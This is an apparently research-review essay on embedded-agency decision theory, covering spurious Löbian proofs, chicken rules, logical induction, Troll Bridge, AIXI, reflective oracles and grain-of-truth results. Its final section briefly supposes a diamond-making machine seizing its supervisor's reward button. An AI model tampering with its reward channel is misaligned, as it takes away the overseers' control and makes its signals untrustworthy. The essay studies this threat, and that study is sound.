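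*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to defining the missing step. It studies several agents who are part of the world they predict and whose policies may be "functionally related". It defines how an agent should expect the others and the environment to respond if she took an action that her current policy never takes. She infers that she is in a universe other than the actual one, and she weights the universes where that action occurs by their prior probability. A set of policies is an embedded equilibrium if each is a best response to expectations formed this way.

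Her supposition is then about which possible world she inhabits, much as Schwarz recommended, and the calculation is exactly defined even for an action of probability zero. The dependence between agents now comes from the prior. If, among universes where she defects, the prior puts most of the weight on those where her twin also defects, she will expect her twin to defect if she does. With a different prior, she could expect her twin to cooperate whatever she does, and the definition does not determine which prior is right.

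## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about its own choice?

Researchers at MIRI and on LessWrong found that an agent that chooses by proving things about its own actions can take the worse of two options because of a valid proof. Such an agent has its own source code and that of its surroundings. It searches for proofs of sentences like "if I output this, the world outputs that" and takes the action with the best proven result. These sentences belong to ordinary arithmetic and a computer can check the proofs, so the method seems to get around the missing graph and the undefined `true` operator.

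### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two programs, A and U, each of which refers to the other by quining. In outline:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
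    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

The arrow is the "if ... then" of formal logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. If the agent does take the $5, then "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true, and so is "if A() = 10, then U() = 10". Now let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The rest is an application of Löb's theorem:

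1. Suppose PA proves P. The agent's search will then turn up a proof that puts the $5 ahead, and the agent will return 5.
2. U returns 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true.
3. The agent has not returned 10, so the second half of P is also true, whatever U would have paid for a 10.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This follows from reading two short programs, and PA can do that reasoning itself, so PA proves □P → P.
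5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true only because it doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer will not help, because the statement is true and the proof will pass every check.

Step 1 ignores that a real program has to stop searching at some point, and the proof might be longer than its limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, based on a 2019 theorem by Andrew Critch, so the argument still holds if the limit is high enough. Nobody has a good estimate of how high that is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem, which is how many symbols the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion might need,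 given a proof of its hypothesis with a known number of symbols. It suggests that an explicit bound would turn arguments like this one "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, since a proof can only lead their agent to take the $5. An agent that looks for any proofs about payoffs, shortest first, takes the $10 here because the honest proof is very short. Vladimir Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out spurious proofs, explains in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this advantage is easy to remove by adding a long, pointless computation to the branch of U that pays $10. The honest proof then has to cover the whole computation, while the spurious proof stays about as short as before because it can skip a branch that the agent never reaches.

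In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives proofs from a separate program and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. He uses Löb's theorem to show that the program can get the agent to take $5 instead of $10 by sending it only valid proofs. Valid reasoning is therefore not enough to ensure that an agent chooses well.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) goes through a similar argument line by line to find the source of the problem. At two points the agent moves from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof". This step requires the agent to know something about the order of its own search, for instance that it would find a proof that the $10 pays nothing before any proof that it pays something else. If the step were always allowed, PA could prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10, and so would be inconsistent. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind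 of self-knowledge is dangerous for an agent that relies on proofs.

### Zero divided by zero

An agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs has a parallel problem. To find out what B's chances are if it takes action A, it calculates

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the expected payoff of taking it means dividing 0 by 0, so the payoff is undefined. A standard Bayesian agent that knows its own source code cannot avoid that certainty, because standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, including what a fixed program outputs. The proof-searching agent, by contrast, could prove any payoff for the action it didn't take.

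No machine can be completely sure what it will do, since hardware can fail. This uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but it doesn't make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent can now calculate what would happen if it went right, but the result describes an agent with damaged circuits, which might do all sorts of other harmful things. The real agent may keep going left for this reason alone, even if the right-hand path is better.

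### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, known as playing chicken with the universe, that prevents the agent from proving what it won't do. Before anything else, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once, which makes the proven sentence false. A sound system proves only truths, so it can't contain such a proof, and the agent never has to act on this rule.

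Slepnev built the rule into a version of updateless decision theory in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It can also tell whether a sentence has a proof, since a program that searches for one stops only if it exists. With a formal system S such as PA, Slepnev's agent goes through three steps:

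1. If S proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a payoff u such that S proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev tries it on Newcomb's problem, with a universe program U that puts $1,000,000 in the second box if A() = 1, which means the agent takes only that box. From the code of U, S can prove that A() = 1 leads to $1,000,000 and A() = 2 to $1,000. Suppose S also proved that A() = 1 leads to $42. The two results for A() = 1 contradict each other, so S would prove A() ≠ 1. The agent's first rule would then make it return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. If S is sound, it therefore proves no spurious payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

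This agent does evaluate an action it won't take, and nobody has to pick an arbitrary limit on proof length or identify the copies of the agent in the world. If someone rewrites U so that the predictor no longer calls A by name, the agent will still one-box as long as S can prove the two versions equivalent. That is an advantage over replacing A with other programs inside U and comparing the payoffs. Benson-Tilsen notes that such replacement would evaluate policies correctly in his setting, but he wants to study agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

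The capacity therefore exists only under narrower conditions. It requires a halting oracle, which no computer is, however fast it runs. It also requires a universe in which S can prove a payoff for every action, and Slepnev says that games between players with different payoffs often fail this requirement.

Benson-Tilsen found that agents of a certain type need some form of the rule. His agent, which also has an oracle, tests possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. If PA proved that the agent won't take an action, every payoff for that action would be provable, and the agent would record whichever it tested first. He proves that the only orders that guarantee the best available payoff are those that begin, for every action, with infinity or the highest possible payoff. The agent would then record a payoff for any action it provably avoids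 that is at least as high as any other action's, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

He still finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework he considers, this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

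### Shorter proofs as better counterfactuals

In the simplest five-and-ten problem, the legitimate proof is shorter than the spurious one. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post had already suggested using proof length to tell legitimate conditionals from spurious ones, and he replied that one could defeat the test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. At a later MIRI workshop, Scott Garrabrant made a deliberately informal conjecture that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is what would really follow if φ were true. The participants tried to refute it and at first could not.

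Sam Eisenstat then found the case in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would presumably have yielded 10. But PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0. Suppose instead that A() = 1 and U() is not 0. Then PA must be consistent. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10". PA also proves that the search succeeded, and so that A() = 1. PA therefore proves that U() = 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

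PA cannot prove that action 1 pays 10, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get nothing. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received nothing and, by similar reasoning, arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

According to Eisenstat, the proof goes wrong by reasoning backward from an effect to its cause. A successful search would cause the agent to return 1, but the proof starts from the 1 and infers that the search succeeded. Pearl's do operator blocks this inference, but nobody has a good equivalent for logic. The example does not require either conditional to be unprovable. If the agent's search stops at proofs of length n, PA can prove both conditionals, but the proof of the wrong one grows only in proportion to log n, while any proof of the right one must be longer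 than n.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the idea by adding things we believe, such as "PA is consistent", to the starting assumptions. Adding A() = 1 makes these assumptions contradictory, so they prove every statement, but some proofs are shorter than others. That the payoff is 10 follows directly from the definition of U, whereas a proof that it is 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. The post's measure gives a value near 1 to a statement with a much shorter proof than its negation, so it gets this case right. An update at the top of the post acknowledges that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revived conjecture too.

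### Logical induction and bets on untaken actions

Perhaps the agents above go wrong because they rely on proof, or on beliefs that already contain every logical truth. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, lets an agent assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. The algorithm simulates a market in sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price serves as the sentence's probability. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares by different strategies. Each day a theorem prover settles more sentences, and the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' combined orders cannot make a worthwhile profit. As a result, no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. If a trader's strategy exploits a reliable pattern, such as a type of sentence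 that always turns out true, its profits let it move the price long before the theorem prover settles the individual cases.

An agent can use this market to choose by looking up the expected payoff conditional on each action and taking the action with the higher payoff. Traders set these expected payoffs through the prices of bets that are void if the agent doesn't take the action in question.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant shows how this can go wrong in a repeated five-and-ten problem. Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money. Every round, it bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The other traders are too poor to move the price, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was accurate and its bet about the $10 is void, so it loses nothing and can repeat both bets forever. The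 market meets the definition of a logical inductor throughout, because the other traders can't profit from a false belief about an action the agent never takes.

This shows that a logical inductor could behave this way, but a typical one might not. A commenter asked whether the rich trader was representative, and another replied that researchers often have to consider the worst case because the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyze. In this simple case, there is a remedy. The agent takes the $10 if the market's prices respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to whatever has been proved. But this remedy depends on proofs, and logical induction is meant for decisions in which the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time.

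Garrabrant considers a more general fix, in which the agent takes each action at random with some small probability ε. The rich trader now loses money whenever the agent happens to take the $10, and in the long run the agent takes the $10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. But some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. If the world contained a button that destroyed it, an agent that kept exploring would eventually press the button.

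Exploration also shows the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts as usual. Garrabrant changes the payoffs so that the agent gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly what the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent is about to explore, and its forecast is the same whichever bill the agent randomly picks. From those rounds, the agent concludes that the $10 always pays more and settles on it. The predictor comes to expect this, so the agent never gets the larger reward.

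Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals at random, the theft may go well, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But an agent that learned from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a policy, would not get the job, because the interviewer would see the policy in its code.

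### Troll Bridge

Playing chicken and random exploration both make sure that the agent might take any of its actions. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a problem in which this very feature leads to a bad decision. He credits all of the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, crossing is worth −10 if PA is inconsistent and +10 otherwise, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. It then reasons in PA:

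1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved a better payoff for crossing, either 0 or +10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something that I actually do, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

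The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded if it had crossed, since the agent is reasoning as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He has no problem with the decision itself, because this agent acts only on proofs and can't prove its own logic consistent.

An agent that uses probabilities also makes the wrong decision. Suppose it knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, its expected payoff from crossing is lower than from staying, so it could only cross because of the chicken rule, and the troll would destroy the bridge.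 The agent can follow this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10, and it stays. It doesn't weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a likely gain of 10, and it would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001.

Experience does not solve this problem. Demski lets the agent face the bridge repeatedly and explore at random, with a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. An agent that uses logical induction may cross successfully for a long time, earning +10 each time, but it stops crossing once it notices the Löbian proof. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough, because it crosses on purpose from the start and the results keep confirming its optimism.

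One commenter thought the agent's reasoning sounded sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski agreed that this wasn't obviously pathological, but compared it to choosing a move in chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before she can call it insane. If she starts by assuming "I would have to be crazy to play this, so the rest of my moves would be terrible", she may avoid a good move only because she always avoids it. Demski doesn't expect AI systems to meet many such trolls, and uses the case to test theories of counterfactuals.

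Troll Bridge leaves designers in what Demski calls a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but an agent with the rule fails at the bridge. Counterfactuals based on proof length don't solve the problem, since Troll Bridge was originally invented as an objection to them. *Counterfactual Induction* later built a variant of logical induction on such counterfactuals, which required generalizing the notion of a probability distribution. The variant gives well-defined answers about impossible worlds, but those answers can still be wrong.

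Demski suggested a way out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He argues that what an agent expects if it were to act (its counterfactual expectation) should equal what it expects given that it acts (its conditional expectation), because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he would not have the agent calculate the counterfactual expectation from the conditional one. Suppose that both are +10 for crossing. In step 1 of the Löbian argument, the agent imagines a proof that crossing leads to −10. This lowers the conditional expectation but need not change the counterfactual one, so the imagined agent still crosses, for a sensible reason, and the bridge holds. The argument therefore fails before it reaches Löb's theorem. Demski still needed to explain why the two expectations should agree in real situations when no rule forces them to. He hoped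 that suitable constraints on learning would bring them together, and wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

### Proposals from late 2026

No person or AI system appears to have published a solution by early December 2026, and recent proposals differ on whether to look for one. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the question is badly posed because there are no counterlogicals about a program's output to discover, and that functional decision theory is ill-defined because it needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares had called the difficulty technical, but jessicata considers it philosophical as well. If jessicata is right, the search for the correct counterfactuals should stop, but an agent facing a $5 bill and a $10 bill still needs some procedure that gets it to take the $10.

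*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to show why an agent's claims about what would have happened had it chosen differently are hard to test by observation. A robot called SophistBot guarantees the shortest route and delivers a pizza in an hour. The customer finds a 15-minute route and sues. SophistBot replies that the trip would have taken six hours if it had used that route. Because the robot is deterministic, it could not have taken the other route, so no observation can contradict its claim.

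The same writer, transhumanist_atom_understander, has begun to redesign the agents. *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* objects to programs that search for a proof in favor of one action and do something else "otherwise", as the five-and-ten agent does. The proposed alternative searches for proofs in favor of every action at once, acts on the first it finds, and runs forever if it finds none. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (3 December 2026) points out an advantage of this design. If PA were inconsistent, the new agent's action would depend on the order of its search, whereas the older agents would reliably take the one action for which they seek a proof. That could matter for problems like Troll Bridge, where the agent infers from its own action that PA is inconsistent. So far the writer has applied the design to the prisoner's dilemma, and somebody still has to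 specify for each agent what counts as a proof that it should cooperate or defect.

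## Can an agent's model of the world include the agent itself?

The agents that searched for proofs had the complete source code of their universe from the start, but most agents have to learn what kind of world they are in. Alignment arguments often describe an ideal learner that considers every way the world might be, discards the possibilities its observations rule out, and acts as well as possible given those that remain. Alexei, the video-game player from Demski and Garrabrant, is such a learner, and none of the games he might be playing contains him.

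### AIXI

Marcus Hutter turned this picture into a formula in 2000 and named the resulting agent AIXI. At every step AIXI sends out an action a and gets back an observation o and a numerical reward r. It tries to collect as much reward as it can between the current step, k, and a final step, m. To do so, it gives a weight to every possible record of observations and rewards:

W(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁ … aₘ) = o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ

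U is a universal computer, which means it can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. It takes AIXI's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so every extra bit halves a program's weight. This is Solomonoff's method of prediction with actions added. AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

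where the square brackets show what each operation ranges over. The calculation runs backward from the final step, much as Shannon's procedure runs backward from finished games of chess. Where it is AIXI's turn, the formula takes the best action. Where it is the environment's turn, the formula averages over the possible responses according to their weights.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward for pressing the left button, and the other is 12 bits long and gives the same reward for pressing the right one. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the shorter program as four times as likely and presses left. If no reward comes, the shorter program's prediction was false, so AIXI drops it from the sum and presses right from then on.

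According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is ideal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although other agents can get more reward in some environments. Demski and Garrabrant remark that being optimal on average in this way is essentially the definition of AIXI.

AIXI also avoids the five-and-ten problem. Each program in its model takes AIXI's actions as input, so no program predicts which action AIXI will take, and AIXI never has to consider an action that its model rules out.

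### A world with AIXI in it

AIXI is uncomputable. Finding W exactly requires determining which programs eventually print a given record, and no general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without printing anything more. That alone wouldn't make AIXI a bad definition of ideal behavior, since nobody can build the full chess tree either. Demski and Garrabrant are more worried that AIXI is uncomputable while all of its hypotheses are computable.

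If AIXI ran on a machine inside the universe, a program that simulated the universe would have to compute what AIXI does. No program can do this in every situation, though one might match AIXI's actions in a particular run, for instance if AIXI settled into pressing the same button forever. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so none of them contains AIXI. Likewise, if two AIXIs met, neither would have a hypothesis that contains the other.

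More powerful machines do not remove the mismatch. If the hypotheses can consult a halting oracle, the agent that averages over them needs a stronger oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes this regress for prediction. Whichever deterministic oracle one adds, the best predictor for the enlarged set of hypotheses is still too hard to compute with that oracle.

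This matters less for prediction than one might expect. If a program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI always assigns the actual observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program assigns them. AIXI's total log loss can therefore exceed the program's by at most ten bits, however long AIXI runs. This bound holds for every program on the list even if none of them describes the world correctly, so AIXI will still predict about as well as the best of them.

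There is no similar guarantee for actions. According to Demski and Garrabrant, all existing results about how well AIXI acts assume that its hypotheses include the true environment. Without that assumption, a Bayesian agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its probabilities may not match how often things happen.

### The grain of truth

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces this condition to the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who studied infinitely repeated games in 1993. In their setting, each player updates her beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule and plays the best strategy given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other and come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.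 The proof requires a grain of truth, which means that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others, and must also appear in their beliefs about her. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where it is met. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other follows a strategy from the same list. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The list also includes the strategy that never defects first. A player who grows confident that the other is about to defect will want to defect a little earlier and then keep defecting, which is also a strategy on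 the list. Both players therefore have a grain of truth whatever their priors, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

If one adds Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, to the list of strategies, the best strategy may no longer be on the list. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about. A list of all possible strategies would contain every best reply, but it would be uncountably infinite, so no useful prior could give each strategy a positive probability.

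Other game theorists proved that the difficulty was general. In papers of 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar considered games like matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. He showed that no set of strategies for such games can meet four conditions together, which Wyeth and colleagues state as follows:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
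- The set is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a non-random one that only ever does things the first does with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. Suppose we shift each player's payoffs in matching pennies by a tiny random amount. A rational player randomizes only if she expects exactly the same payoff from both actions, which now has probability zero, so each player makes a definite choice. An opponent who could predict that choice would exploit it, so the players either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

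Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent modeling a world that includes itself to someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build something different, so any definite map will be wrong.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

One way to make an agent's model of a world that includes the agent accurate is to let both the model and the world be partly random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) works this out for programs. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

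The oracle needs randomness to handle a machine that asks it whether the machine will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the machine would output 1 only 40% of the time, and the oracle would then have to answer no every time. The only consistent option is to answer yes exactly half the time, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability one half, where the rules let the oracle randomize.

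Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle can answer every such question consistently, and built an agent that makes its choices with one. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and utilities between 0 and 1. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected utility of each action, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent asks the oracle whether the program E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. If the answer is yes, the agent takes action 1. It never simulates anyone, so two such agents cannot get stuck simulating each other.

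In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads, and suppose the player who wants a match faces an opponent who shows heads with probability h. Then u(1) is h, u(0) is 1 − h, and E outputs 1 with probability h. The player therefore asks whether her opponent is more likely to show heads than tails, while her opponent asks whether she is more likely to show tails than heads. If h were above one half, she would always show heads, so her opponent would always show tails and h would be 0. A similar contradiction follows if h is below one half. Both must therefore show heads exactly half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

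Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents like these always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it. They assumed that the agents knew the game and each other's programs. Leike and colleagues extended the method to agents that have to learn. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable ones. It also contains the best strategies of agents with suitable priors over that same set, so an agent's hypotheses include the agent itself.

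Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say that the earlier paper did not fully solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, and they supply the missing proof. Bayesian players with these beliefs approach an equilibrium in any computable repeated game that they know. In a game she doesn't know, a Bayesian player may avoid an action forever because it might do permanent harm, and so never learn that it was safe. Players who use Thompson sampling still approach an equilibrium. Such a player draws one hypothesis at random according to her current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

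These results don't contradict the earlier impossibility theorems because the new set of strategies breaks their assumptions. It violates Nachbar's third condition because it contains a strategy that goes through all machines in order and at round t does the opposite of the oracle's output for machine number t. Every non-random strategy is somewhere in that order, so this strategy differs from each of them in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers, which the new framework does not allow. Some machines also never halt, and the oracle can fill in their missing probabilities so that two actions in matching pennies have exactly equal value.

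### What reflective oracles assume

Leike and colleagues found a procedure that approximates a reflective oracle by making a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although one never knows how close the current guess is. Their oracle is weaker than a halting oracle because its random answers conceal whether a program halts.

The larger assumption is that everyone shares the same oracle. When two drivers meet on a narrow road and want to pass safely, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. If they share a reflective oracle, they will always play an equilibrium, but only because the oracle in effect determines which one. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for players in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They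 consider it sensible for one agent predicting itself, and think the results should hold even if the rest of the world never consults an oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also need a version of the assumption for physics, since their agent's world must be computable with the oracle that the agent uses.

These oracles also don't settle what would happen if the agent acted differently. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a program that takes an action as input and returns the outcome, holding the other players' choices fixed. This is causal decision theory, so two identical agents of this kind still defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

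### Predicting one's own actions

Alignment researchers often say that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Wyeth (2025) reported in a LessWrong post that he could not find a solid formal proof of this claim and had investigated it with Hutter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way to put AIXI into its own model, which they call joint AIXI. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's method to the whole record of actions and observations, as if one unknown program had produced both.

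Ordinary AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence about its environment. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions well, so their predictions about everything else also count for more. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn that a world simply repeats each action back to the agent, a pattern a person would notice in seconds. For some sequence of actions, it never becomes reliably confident of the pattern, and the probability it gives to the whole record of repetitions falls toward zero. Ordinary AIXI always gives that record at least some fixed positive probability, because "the world repeats my action" is one of its hypotheses. The proof of joint AIXI's failure builds on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who used the predictor's own forecasts to construct a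 sequence that keeps misleading it.

The failure in this world disappears if one rescales Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs stop printing. With it, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this also works for environments that involve chance.

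The failure also depends on someone choosing the agent's actions in order to cause trouble. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a misleading sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments, so neither the common claim that this kind of agent fails nor the opposite claim has been proved.

With a reflective oracle, the repeated-action problem disappears. Kusum shows that a Solomonoff-style predictor with such an oracle learns any computable rule about some of the symbols, even if an adversary picks all the others. The proof compares it with a rival predictor that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the first predictor's forecasts everywhere else. An ordinary predictor may not have this rival among its hypotheses, because its own forecasts are too hard to compute. The reflective predictor's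 hypotheses have access to its forecasts, so they include the rival, and the predictor can do worse than the rival only by a limited amount, which depends on the length of the description the rule needs. The result also covers rules that involve chance, while whether an ordinary predictor can learn such rules is still an open question. The result concerns only prediction, so it does not show that an agent with these beliefs would act well.

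*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines self-prediction with reflective oracles and adds a rule for action. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and acts on those predictions. The paper constructs a set of such hypotheses that includes all computable universes and gives these agents a grain of truth about each other. Agents with a grain of truth converge on strategies that are each close to the best reply, given that agent's beliefs about itself and about how the others resemble it.

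This construction also supplies a prior, which the paper's definition of equilibrium had left open. Simpler universes get more weight, and a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated programs. An agent with this prior will therefore tend to expect similar agents to do what it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. How strongly it expects this depends on the choice of universal computer, which can change the length of every description by up to a fixed amount.

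The mismatch between AIXI and its hypotheses can be resolved, but under narrower conditions than the prose suggested. Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong when an agent predicts itself and the mismatch remains, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that an agent can predict itself without the mismatch. The solution does not cover Emmy, the embedded agent, because she is smaller than her world. A model that described her in every detail would have to be as big as she is. Agents with reflective oracles have unlimited computing power and know everything that follows from their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new safety lab, still listed among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

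### Finding the diamonds

All of these agents pursue a number that arrives with their observations. In AIXI's formula, each program's output includes the rewards. The diamond-making computer that Nate Soares described for MIRI instead has a goal about the world itself, which is to make diamond. Soares defined diamond as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and he set no limits on what the machine could take apart to get the carbon.

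To adapt AIXI, one would replace the sum of rewards, rₖ + … + rₘ, with the amount of diamond in the universe. But AIXI's programs are black boxes. Any diamonds that a program represents are somewhere in its working memory, and programs with the same output can use their memory very differently. One might track every atom, another might track quantum fields, and a third might calculate what the camera will see without representing anything behind it. No single instruction to count carbon atoms would work on all three. Even for the first, somebody would have to specify which patterns of bits stand for carbon, and AIXI considers far too many programs to label by hand. A reflective oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about what a program outputs.

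One way around this is to give the machine a reward channel. A supervisor presses a button whenever the machine does something that seems useful for making diamonds, and the programmers mark the button's signal as what the machine should maximize. This is much easier, since they only have to identify one input. But a capable machine might seize the button, much as a program might pry open the box in Soares's other example. Soares also doubted that having a highly intelligent system maximize a signal controlled by somebody much less intelligent would always produce good behavior.

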